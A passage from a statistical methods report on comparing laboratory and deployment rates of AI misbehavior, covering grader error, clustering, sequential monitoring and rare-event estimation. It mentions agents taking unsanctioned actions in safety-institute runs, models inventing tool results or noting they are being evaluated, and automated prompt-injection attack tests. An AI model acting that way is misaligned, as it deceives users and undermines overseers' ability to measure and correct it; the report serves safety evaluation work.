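| One Rogan–Gladen correction for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, calibrated separately | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the error worse because it divided by a small value of s − f. PPI++, which starts from the hand-labeled average and adjusts it with the grader's scores, got the direction right but overstated the difference. These results are for accuracy on a benchmark, with an unusually poor grader. When s − f is near 0.8, dividing by it amplifies errors by a factor of only about 1.25. For rare misbehaviors, the main danger is a change in f that is small in absolute terms but large relative to p.

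Fiedler recommends estimating s − f separately for each group and reporting the difference with its confidence interval. A shared correction can still be wrong when that interval includes zero. On math questions, the intervals included zero, but with one grader the shared correction showed Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were almost exactly equal.

To estimate the grader's errors in the field, the developer should hand-label outputs from the same random sample as the field data. Dobi and colleagues warn that a validation set chosen for convenience can give wrong estimates if the grader is less accurate on widely viewed or high-risk content.

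### Clustering and the choice of unit

Counting related events from the same prompt, user, run or incident as separate evidence makes a comparison look more precise than it is.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models in 122 agent runs. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them across 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. AISI compared models in one setting, but the same clustering problem arises when comparing laboratory and field rates.

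| Unit counted | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 17 in 43 runs | 2 in 35 runs | 0.003 |
| Runs with at least one action | 9 of 43 | 1 of 35 | 0.03 |

The p-values are this report's own calculations, using the conditional test for actions and Fisher's exact test for runs. AISI also writes that the 19 actions belonged to a few connected behaviors and were not separate incidents. If they amounted to five or fewer incidents, the result would not be significant even if Mythos 5 had caused all of them. The runs were not fully independent either, because some agents used material left by an earlier agent. The plan should therefore specify both the unit of analysis and the test before anyone sees the counts.

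The usual measure of lost information is the design effect, D, the factor by which clustering increases the variance. For clusters of c trials each,

D = 1 + (c − 1) × ICC

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0 if trials in the same cluster are no more alike than other trials, and 1 if trials in the same cluster always have the same outcome. If a developer draws ten responses to each of 1,000 prompts and the ICC is 0.2, the design effect, D, is 2.8. The 10,000 responses then carry about as much information as 3,600 independent ones.

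The number of events required also rises by a factor of D. With equal exposures and independent events, 24.5 expected laboratory events are enough to detect a doubling. If D is 3 in both settings, the minimum detectable ratio for the same samples rises from 2 to about 3.1 (own calculations).

The negative binomial distribution describes counts from clusters whose underlying rates differ. It assumes that the rates follow a gamma distribution. If m is the expected count in one cluster and v is the squared relative standard deviation of the rates, then

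Var(X) = m + v × m²

When v = 0, this is the Poisson variance. Dividing by m gives a design effect of 1 + v × m.

Mythos 5 took 17 actions in 43 runs, an average of 0.40 per run. If the actions had followed a Poisson distribution, about 14 runs would have contained at least one, but only nine did. A negative binomial distribution that matches both the average and the number of affected runs has v ≈ 4.1 and D ≈ 2.6 (own calculation). An estimate based on nine affected runs is very uncertain, but it suggests that treating the actions as independent would considerably overstate the evidence.

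For N independent clusters with a total expected count of m_total, the squared relative error of the total is

1/m_total + v/N

Running more trials on the same prompts reduces 1/m_total but not v/N, which falls only when the developer adds prompts. With 100 prompts and v = 4, the squared relative error never falls below 0.04, the same as with 25 independent events. Even with unlimited field data, the minimum detectable ratio would be about 1.75 (own calculation).

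Days can form clusters too. Pinterest averages its daily estimates over a week, and Dobi and colleagues give the factor by which correlation between days inflates the variance of that average:

1 + 2 × Σ (1 − l/7) × ρ_l, summed over l = 1 to 6

Here ρ_l is the correlation between estimates l days apart. If the correlation is 0.5 for adjacent days and halves with each further day, the factor is 2.4, and a week of data gives about as much information as three independent days (own calculation). With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the smallest weekly changes Pinterest can typically detect are 5% to 6.5% of the average rate. Dobi and colleagues treat the formula behind such figures as a best case because it ignores this correlation.

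Unequal sampling also reduces the effective sample size. A developer can find more events with the same grading budget by oversampling suspicious conversations, then weighting each one to restore its real share of traffic. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, oversampling raised the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Much stronger oversampling made the interval 2.9 times as wide as the narrowed one, because a few conversations with huge weights dominated the estimate. The effective sample size, which is (Σ a_i)² / Σ a_i² for weights a_i, fell to about 1% of the real one.

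### Rates that shift between deployments

The ratio itself may vary between deployments as users, tasks and surrounding software change, and week-to-week changes in real traffic add to this variation. Collecting more conversations from a single deployment cannot remove it.

Suppose the logarithm of the true ratio varies between deployments with standard deviation t around a typical value, ln R. The minimum detectable value of R follows from the planning formula:

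1. For a given deployment, the observed ln R̂ has a sampling error with standard deviation S. This error is independent of the variation between deployments.
2. The two variances add, so ln R̂ varies around ln R with standard deviation √(S² + t²).
3. A two-sided 5% test with 80% power therefore needs ln R = 2.80 × √(S² + t²).
4. As both samples grow, S approaches zero but t does not change.

The minimum detectable ratio therefore cannot fall below

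R_min = e^(2.80 t)

The table gives this floor for one deployment and for the average of four independent deployments, which replaces t with t/√4 (own calculation).

| t | Factor for a shift of one standard deviation | Floor, one deployment | Floor, average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.15 |
| 0.2 | 1.22 | 1.75 | 1.32 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| 1.0 | 2.72 | 16 | 4.1 |

If half of all deployments have ratios within a factor of 1.5 of the typical one, t is about 0.6 and the floor for a single deployment is about 5.4. These figures assume t is known and would be higher if it were estimated from only a few deployments. Equivalence tests also have a floor, since showing agreement with 80% power when the typical ratio is 1 requires a margin of at least e^(2.93 t), or 1.8 for t = 0.2 (own calculations).

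The floor does not apply when a developer asks only whether this model misbehaved more often in this particular deployment. The developer can then set t to zero, and enough data will give an answer. But a developer who asks whether the laboratory test generally gives too low a rate, or whether the latest gap is larger than usual, has to include t.

Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, add the two variances in the same way for vaccine data. They estimate the variance from systematic error with negative controls, which are outcomes the vaccine should not affect. For a flu vaccine they chose 93, including bruised toes and hepatitis C. If the estimated ratios for these outcomes differ from 1 by more than chance can explain, something other than the vaccine must be responsible. They advise against asking experts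 to guess the size of this error, because in their experience people severely underestimate it, especially in their own studies. An AI developer could estimate t from the ratios observed for earlier models, or from repeated comparisons where nothing relevant had changed.

### Testing many categories

Safety tests usually cover many kinds of misbehavior. If a developer tests 20 independent categories at the 5% level and no rates differ, the chance of at least one false alarm is up to 64%.

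The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. For 20 categories, each test uses a level of 0.25%, so z_α/2 rises from 1.96 to 3.02. In the planning formula, (z_α/2 + z_β)² rises from 7.85 to 14.9, so each category needs 1.9 times as many events. With 24.5 expected laboratory events and equal exposures, the minimum detectable ratio rises from 2 to about 2.5. If the laboratory test found no events and exposures were equal, the developer would need ten field events instead of six to show a difference. The required number of events grows slowly beyond 20 categories. With 100 categories, each needs 2.4 times as many events as a single category tested alone (own calculations).

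The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict because it limits the expected share of false findings among reported findings. The analyst sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most i × 0.05/K. The categories with the i smallest p-values count as findings. The method suits a developer who wants a list of gaps to investigate and can tolerate a few false ones.

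The largest observed gap among the categories also tends to overstate the true gap, because it is often the largest partly by chance. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) study this problem in *Measurement Under Selection*, where they search for types of question on which a language model makes more errors. They choose candidate patterns on one half of the data and check them on the other. In simulations with no real patterns, the Benjamini–Hochberg method with a 10% limit produced at least one false finding in 4.6% to 6.6% of audits. The check on new data reduced this to about 1.5%.

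Such safeguards do not make up for small samples. With 115 to 160 questions per audit, the method proposed by Repantis and colleagues confirmed a real 15-percentage-point difference less than 10% of the time. It needed a difference of 36 to 47 points to reach 80% power.

Several modest problems together can have a large effect. For the samples that could detect a doubling, with 24.5 expected laboratory events, the minimum detectable ratio rises from 2 to about 4.3 if D is 2 in both settings, t is 0.2, and the developer applies a Bonferroni correction for 20 categories. If, in addition, half of the laboratory events are false flags (φ = 1), the smallest detectable true ratio is about 7.5 (own calculation).

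### Repeated looks at the field data

A developer monitoring a deployed model may test the accumulated data every week. Each test adds another chance that random variation will cause a false alarm. With 50 equally spaced tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 32%. If the developer instead tests each week's data separately, the chance over a year is about 93% (own calculations).

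Vaccine safety researchers faced the same problem. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes how the US Vaccine Safety Datalink, which analyzes health records, adopted sequential tests because it planned to check for problems every week. The usual method is now the maximized sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* describes its use with monthly data.

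Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, explain the method for Poisson counts. In the AI case, let μ be the number of field events expected so far if R = 1, which is the laboratory rate multiplied by the number of conversations scored. Let x be the number observed. Whenever x is above μ, the analyst calculates

LLR = μ − x + x × ln(x/μ)

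This log-likelihood ratio makes the same kind of comparison as the likelihood-ratio test, with R = 1 as the null hypothesis. The developer signals a higher field rate as soon as the LLR reaches a critical value, or stops without a signal if μ reaches a preset limit T first. The critical value keeps the chance of a false alarm over the whole period at 5%.

Suppose the laboratory rate is 20 per 100,000 and the developer scores 10,000 conversations a week, so two events are expected each week if R = 1. With T = 20, monitoring lasts up to ten weeks. If the developer requires at least three events before any signal, the critical value is 3.288. After three weeks the expected count, μ, is 6. Thirteen events would give an LLR of 3.05, which is too low for a signal, but 14 would give 3.86 and produce one. A single one-sided test at that time would have given a signal with only 11 events (own calculations).

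The developer can calculate the expected time to detection in four steps:

1. For each possible number of events, find the largest μ at which that number would trigger a signal.
2. Simulate events arriving at R times the expected rate, and record the value of μ at the first signal in each simulation.
3. Average those values over the simulations that signal before μ reaches T.
4. Divide the average by the number of events expected per week if R = 1.

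Kulldorff and Silva calculate these averages exactly instead of simulating them. The next table gives their results for T = 20 and at least three events. The weeks column applies these results to the example (own calculation). It assumes continuous monitoring, so weekly tests would add a short delay.

| True R | Power | Average μ at the signal | Average weeks to the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 49% | 8.65 | 4.3 |
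| 2 | 94% | 6.62 | 3.3 |
| 3 | Over 99% | 2.53 | 1.3 |
| 4 | Over 99% | 1.37 | 0.7 |

For larger ratios, a simple approximation is to divide the critical value by R × ln R − R + 1, the average growth of the LLR per expected event. This gives 2.5 for R = 3 and 1.3 for R = 4. For R = 2 it gives 8.5, which is too high because the exact average leaves out monitoring periods that end without a signal (own calculations).

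Rarer misbehaviors take much longer to detect. At a laboratory rate of 1 per 100,000 and the same number of conversations a week, a doubling would take 66 weeks on average to produce a signal.

Repeated testing reduces power relatively little. A single test at μ = 20 would have 60% power for R = 1.5, compared with 49% for MaxSPRT, and repeated testing raises the minimum detectable ratio from about 1.7 to about 1.8 (own calculations, the last by interpolation). For R = 2, raising the required minimum number of events from one to three increases power from 92% to 94% and shortens the average time to a signal. Kulldorff and Silva recommend a minimum of three to six events.

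This version of MaxSPRT treats the expected count as known, which is a more serious problem for AI developers. If the true laboratory rate is twice the estimate, an identical field rate looks like a doubling, and the chance of a false alarm is 94% rather than 5%. An error that large would not be unusual in the opening case, which had only two laboratory events. Schuemie and colleagues also describe a binomial version that, like the conditional test, does not need a known rate.

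Background rates can also change over time. When the Vaccine Safety Datalink tried out its system, an older whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, contrary to earlier studies. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* attributes this to strong trends in recorded seizure rates, which were probably due to improved data collection.

To measure how much such errors matter, Schuemie and colleagues took outcomes that the flu vaccine should not affect and compared their rates in the 28 days after vaccination with rates from the previous year. They repeated the test over nine months.

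| Adjustment | False alarms |
|---|---|
| None | 28.0% |
| MaxSPRT only | 18.3% |
| Systematic error only | 10.8% |
| Both | 5.4% |

Adjusting only for repeated looks left most of the false alarms in place. Comparing each person's risk after vaccination with the same person's risk at other times gave a false alarm rate of only 4.3%, without any adjustment. A better comparison group can therefore reduce false alarms more than a statistical correction does.

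Sequential tests also assume that data from earlier looks stay the same, as *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out. A developer who switches to a new grader and rescores old conversations changes the counts behind past decisions, so the original critical value no longer guarantees a 5% false alarm rate. The developer can keep the old grader until the monitoring period ends, or start a new period with a new critical value.

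## What laboratory evaluations of current size can resolve

Current safety tests range from a handful of agent runs to tens of thousands of responses. Most of them reveal little about misbehaviors rarer than about 1 in 1,000, even if the prompts resemble real use and the model behaves the same when it recognizes a test.

### Sizes of current tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, reports the size of several tests of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios. A browser test allowed ten attempts in each of 129 environments. Anthropic also runs a broad audit for misaligned behavior, which *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary, reports as 2,300 sessions per model,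 drawn from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios.

The table compares these tests with some public prompt sets. For each, it gives the one-sided 95% upper limit on the misbehavior rate if no misbehavior were found. The last column assumes that repeated attempts at a scenario always have the same outcome, so the limit depends only on the number of scenarios (own calculation).

| Test | Trials | Rate left open, per 100,000 | Same, counting only scenarios |
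|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1,190 | 1,190 |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 950 | 950 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 750 | 750 |
| AdvBench | 520 | 570 | 570 |
| Anthropic, browser attacks | 1,290 | 230 | 2,300 |
| SafetyBench, Chinese subset | 2,100 | 140 | 140 |
| Anthropic, behavioral audit | 2,300 | 130 | 260 |
| Anthropic, computer-use attacks | 2,800 | 107 | 19,000 |
| Anthropic, coding attacks | 8,000 | 37 | 7,200 |

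A run of AdvBench that found no misbehavior would be compatible with all five ChatGPT field rates that Williams and colleagues reported, which ranged from 4.6 to 110 per 100,000 turns.

Only one of Anthropic's three attack tests, the browser test, had no successful attacks against Opus 5, and only with the strongest safeguards on. Under the same safeguards, one of 1,290 attempts had succeeded against the older Opus 4.8, so the drop to zero is no evidence of a real difference.

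The number of scenarios matters because attacks tend to succeed repeatedly in the same scenarios. In the computer-use test with extended thinking, the attacker succeeded in 0.54% of attempts, or about 15 times, always in the same scenario. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the success rate would be 0.30% to 0.88%. But the 95% interval for the share of scenarios that are vulnerable is 0.2% to 34%.

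In the coding test, about 45 attacks succeeded, all in 13 of the 40 scenarios. A negative binomial distribution that matches these figures has a design effect of about 6. With unlimited field data, the minimum detectable ratio would therefore be about 2.8, compared with 1.5 if successes were independent (own calculations). The null hypothesis would have to be that the ratio equals a predicted value, R0, because the attacker had practiced on the same scenarios.

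Tests of single responses can be much larger. Opus 5 gave harmless responses to 96.34% of harmful requests, with a margin of 0.16 percentage points. That margin implies about 53,000 independent responses if it is a 95% interval, or about 14,000 if it is a standard error. Long agent tasks allow far fewer runs. Anthropic ran its simulated influence campaigns eight times for each scenario and difficulty level, and eight runs without misbehavior would give a 95% upper bound of 31% on the misbehavior rate (own calculations).

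Outsiders often cannot make such calculations. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful outputs and trials.

### Kaur's audit of eight public test suites

In a preprint from the research group of the security company APIsec, Kaur also calculated how well eight public test suites, with between 250 and 2,100 prompts each, could detect an improvement in safety. For each suite size, Kaur simulated 8,000 comparisons between a model with a harm rate of 1% and one with a rate of 0.5%.

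The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives similar results (last column, own calculation with a one-sided 5% test).

| Suite | Prompts | Power in Kaur's simulations | Power from the standard formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 15.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 20.5% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 23.9% |
| SafetyBench, Chinese subset | 2,100 | 59.3% | 59.2% |

None of the eight suites reaches 80% power. When the higher rate is 8% instead of 1%, half of them do. Kaur's requirement of 3,679 prompts per model for 80% power also agrees with the formula:

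n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p_1(1 − p_1) + p_2(1 − p_2)] / (p_1 − p_2)²

n = 6.18 × (0.0099 + 0.004975) / 0.005² ≈ 3,679

For a two-sided test, replacing 6.18 with 7.85 gives about 4,670, which matches Kaur's figure. For the one-sided test, the planning formula based on the log ratio gives about 3,860 (own calculation).

The smallest suite's power depends on which test is used. With 250 prompts, the expected counts are 2.5 and 1.25. A score test reaches significance with three events in one group and none in the other, and has about 14.8% power, which matches Kaur's simulation. Fisher's exact test requires five events against none and has about 4% power (own calculations).

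The suites also measure different things. XSTest measures how often a model refuses safe prompts, while SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur used only their sizes, so the audit does not rank their quality.

A comparison with field data can need fewer laboratory trials because the field sample may be very large. The next table gives the minimum detectable ratio when the field rate is known exactly (own calculation, two-sided 5% test, 80% power).

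| Laboratory trials | Laboratory rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 4.1 | 22 | 150 |
| 520 | 2.8 | 11 | 71 |
| 2,100 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 18 |
| 8,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 7.0 |

A test as large as AdvBench can detect a tripling of a 1% rate. At a laboratory rate of 0.01%, the same test would miss a fiftyfold increase more than 20% of the time.

### How much a clean run proves

A clean run can be strong evidence if the misbehavior would otherwise be common. Kaur compares two hypotheses, a harm rate p and half that rate. The likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable n clean trials are under the lower rate, is

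[(1 − p/2) / (1 − p)]^n ≈ e^(np/2)

The table gives Kaur's results for 520 prompts, converted from bits into likelihood ratios.

| Higher rate, p | No harmful outputs | One harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 in favor of the lower rate | 6.8 in favor of the lower rate |
| 0.5% | 3.7 in favor of the lower rate | 1.8 in favor of the lower rate |
| 0.1% | 1.3 in favor of the lower rate | 1.5 in favor of the higher rate |
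| 0.01% | 1.03 in favor of the lower rate | 1.95 in favor of the higher rate |
| 0.001% | 1.003 in favor of the lower rate | 1.99 in favor of the higher rate |

If an analyst considered rates of 0.5% and 1% equally likely before the test, a clean run would make 0.5% about 14 times as likely as 1%. At p = 0.01%, the same result would hardly change the analyst's view, because even a model that never misbehaves would be only 1.05 times as likely to produce a clean run (own calculation).

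Kaur concludes that a run with no failures is stronger evidence than a single failure when p is above about 0.13%, and weaker when p is below that. At p = 1%, a single failure also favors the lower rate, because the expected number of failures is 2.6 under the lower rate and 5.2 under the higher one.

How strong the evidence must be depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose a regulator judges that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts with even odds that the model is safe. The regulator then needs a likelihood ratio of 100, which takes 915 clean prompts at p = 1% and 92,097 at p = 0.01%.

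Skilled attackers can provide more evidence per trial. In Kaur's example, a campaign of attacks would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, so one failed campaign favors the safe hypothesis by nine to one. At p = 0.1%, the same evidence would take about 4,400 prompts without misbehavior. But the whole campaign counts as one trial, because each attack builds on the last. The percentages are illustrative, and Kaur writes that almost no laboratory reports its own figures. A campaign's result also doesn't give a misbehavior rate that a developer could compare with the field rate.

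### Mistaking an empty cell for an absence

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (Mao, 2026) gives an example of how zeros can mislead. Mao made a software tool fail at eight rates, from 1 in 5 to 1 in 10,000, and tested how three small language models explained the failure. Mao predicted that the explanations would get longer as failures became rarer, then suddenly shrink once failures were rare enough.

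At the three lowest rates, all 90 combinations of model and test conditions recorded no failures. Each combination, or cell, had only 50 trials, so the probability of an empty cell was (1 − p)^50:

| Failure rate | Expected failures per cell | Probability of an empty cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 | 95.1% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.025 | 97.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.005 | 99.5% |

The cells were empty because there had been no failures to explain. Mao calls their resemblance to the predicted collapse an "empty-tail artifact". When Mao forced a failure in each cell, models that had to explain it immediately still wrote 17 to 19 words on average.

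Even 90 cells without a failure were weak evidence. If the cells were independent, they would contain an average of 2.4 failures in total, with a 9% chance of none. But Mao used the same random seed for every cell at a given rate. If this produced identical draws, the 90 cells amounted to three independent sequences, with a 92% chance of no failures (own calculation).

Readers of safety reports can make the same mistake. Anthropic reports, without a margin of error, that Opus 5 gave harmless responses to 100% of harmful child-safety requests. The usual standard error, √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), is zero when the observed rate of harmful responses, p̂, is zero, so it cannot measure the remaining uncertainty. On the same test, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.95% with a margin of 0.05 points, which suggests very roughly 2,000 to 8,000 responses. A perfect score would be compatible with a harm rate of up to about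 150 per 100,000 such requests if there were 2,000 responses, or about 40 if there were 8,000 (own calculation). Publishing this upper limit beside each perfect score would avoid the problem.

### Extrapolating to rates below one in n

A test of n prompts with one response each rarely contains an event with a rate below 1/n. But some prompts come closer to causing a failure than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these differences to forecast what will happen with many more queries. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the probability that a response to it shows the behavior. The method has four steps:

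1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores. S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ.
4. For a larger number of queries, n, set S = 1/n. This gives ψ_n = −(ln n + b)/a, the approximate score of the riskiest query among n.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. From the first point to the second, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the straight line continues, −ln p falls by another third with each tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would have an elicitation probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7% (own calculation).

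Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries. They also forecast power-seeking and similar choices by models with different instructions. Their longest forecasts covered about three orders of magnitude. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, with the corresponding factor in brackets. The log-normal method fits all the scores instead of only the highest.

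| Quantity forecast | Jones and colleagues' method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among n queries | 1.7 (50) | 2.4 (250) |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 (6) | 4.04 (11,000) |
| Probability of at least one failure in n responses, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 (20) | 2.5 (320) |
| Share of instructions that produce misaligned choices | 1.05 (11) | 4.10 (13,000) |

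Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Of the misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. Most of the misuse results concern the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment with sampled responses, forecasts for the riskiest query were off by an average factor of about 1.5 (0.17 in log10 units).

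These errors greatly limit comparisons with the field. Among the misuse results in the table, the forecast of the share of risky queries had the smallest error, 0.76. If its errors are normally distributed on a log scale, this corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.2 in ln R. Using that value as t in the earlier formula for rates that shift between deployments gives a minimum detectable ratio of about 460. An ordinary test of 1,000 queries has a minimum detectable ratio of about 370 for a behavior with a true rate of 1 per 100,000. The forecast would increase power only for behaviors with a true rate below about 0.8 per 100,000 (own calculations).

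Averaging forecasts over many test sets halved the error. This would lower the detectable ratio to about 20, but it takes many more queries. Jones and colleagues give no uncertainty estimates for individual forecasts and assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. A developer could use the method to decide which behaviors to monitor, but a gap between forecast and field rates would often come from forecast error.

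### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes rare outputs more common and then corrects for the change. Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) uses it to estimate how often prompts lead a language model to a particular output. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses it to estimate how often a model responds harmfully to a given query.

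They create an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They sample k responses from this version and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to produce it:

p̂ = (1/k) × Σ h(x_i) × p_original(x_i) / p_unsafe(x_i)

Here h(x_i) is 1 if the grader labels response x_i as harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model responds harmfully once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version half the time. Among 500 responses from the unsafe version, about 250 would be harmful, with an average weight of 0.0002. The estimate would be 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or one in 10,000. In 500 responses from the original model, the expected number of harmful responses would be 0.05 (own calculation).

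Angell and colleagues tested five small open models on the 313 StrongREJECT queries. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its single most likely response to each query, 1.6% of the queries produced a harmful response. With 10,000 sampled responses per query, 74% produced at least one. Importance sampling matched the estimates from the 10,000 responses per query with 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

This gives about the same power as having 10 to 20 times as many laboratory events. In the opening case with unlimited field data, importance sampling would lower the minimum detectable ratio from about 7.3 to between 1.6 and 1.9. But at a rate of one in 10,000, 500 responses that are equivalent to 5,000 to 10,000 ordinary ones would give only the precision of an expected count of 0.5 to 1, so the relative error would be at least 100% (own calculations). The gain may be larger at such rates, since Angell and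 colleagues found that their method helped more for rarer behavior.

These gains apply to individual queries, and small changes in wording can greatly change the estimated probability of a harmful response. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each of 309 queries. For one query, the riskiest rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful response from the model Phi-4 from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

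A field rate averages over all the wordings that people use, so a developer needs enough different prompts to estimate it. Suppose elicitation probabilities follow a log-normal distribution with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. Even if a developer knew the exact probability for each of 313 prompts, the average would have a relative error of about 80%. The minimum detectable ratio would then be roughly 9, even with unlimited field data (own calculation). Importance sampling helps most when many prompts each have a small chance of failure, but helps little when a few rare prompts cause nearly all the failures.

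The lowest estimates are also hard to check, because even 10,000 ordinary responses cannot confirm a probability of 5 in a trillion. If the original model misbehaves in a way that the unsafe version rarely does, the estimate will usually be too low but may still look precise. Angell and colleagues' method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers often lack.

They also used a smaller set of queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a larger one, but in their test the larger set was only 2.3 times the size of the smaller. They split 7,725 rewordings at random, so versions of the same query probably appeared in both sets.

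### Newer methods for rare outputs

Several methods from 2026 avoid building an unsafe model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and spend more of the budget on partly written responses that seem likely to become harmful. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts a similar technique from particle physics called adaptive multilevel splitting.

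*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a way to use patterns in a model's failures to estimate error rates between 0.1% and 0.01%. The estimates have a relative standard error of about 1%, the same as a count of 10,000 independent events. At a rate of 0.01%, ordinary sampling would need 100 million trials to match that. With unlimited field data, this precision would be enough to detect a ratio of about 1.03 between laboratory and field rates (own calculations). But these error rates come from benchmarks that models have nearly mastered, so a field comparison would still need prompts that match real use and a grader for the misbehavior in question.

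*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RareTrap, a method for estimating the probability of a rare event without access to a model's weights. RareTrap approaches the rare event through a series of less extreme ones. At each stage, it finds the prompts with the most severe responses, generates similar prompts, and raises the threshold. The probability of the rare event is the product of the probabilities at each stage.

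Four stages, each with a probability of 10%, would give an overall probability of one in 10,000. With 500 independent prompts at each stage, the estimate would have a relative error of about 27%, the same precision as observing about 14 events in an ordinary test. An ordinary test with the same total of 2,000 prompts would produce an average of 0.2 events (own calculation). The real error would be larger than 27% because later prompts resemble earlier ones and so are not independent. The method also needs a measure of severity that increases gradually. Eshra and colleagues used excessive length and repetition, but a false claim to have finished a task may have no useful intermediate stages.

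Eshra and colleagues applied RareTrap to ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations per estimate. They generated the prompts with a mathematical procedure that picks words using another language model, and the estimates changed considerably with the choice of that model. They therefore describe their results as reference measures for comparing models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often the behavior occurs in deployment.

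## Production traffic scored with the same grader

Developers can rarely compare a laboratory test directly with field data, because the two usually have different prompts and graders. In OpenAI's deployment simulation study, Williams and colleagues avoided both problems by replaying real conversations and using the same grader for both samples.

### How the simulation works

The method has five steps:

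1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with an already released model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, which is called the prefix, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has defined yet.
4. Fix a grading instruction for each known kind, and use the share of flagged replies as the forecast.
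5. After release, apply the same instructions to the new model's real replies.

Step 4 gives the laboratory rate and step 5 gives the field rate, both per reply. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, labeled only the last reply in each conversation. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories. Eleven cover disallowed or sensitive content, such as hate or encouragement of emotional dependence. Eight cover misaligned behavior, such as inventing a tool's results. The remaining category records whether the model wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated.

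| Model | Dates of the conversations | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 7 to November 11, 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 12 to December 9, 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 to January 31, 2026 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 12 to 26, 2026 | 700,000 |

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. Only those for GPT-5.4 came before anyone on the team had seen the field results.

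### Forecasts revised after release

Williams and colleagues registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the field results until April 21, so the final forecasts were blind to the outcome, though they were not true pre-release forecasts.

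The revision made a large difference in some categories. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) contains pre-release forecasts, which the table converts to rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Forecast in the system card | Revised forecast | Realized rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 47.1 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 46.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 20.1 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 9.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
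| Self-harm | 2.7 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

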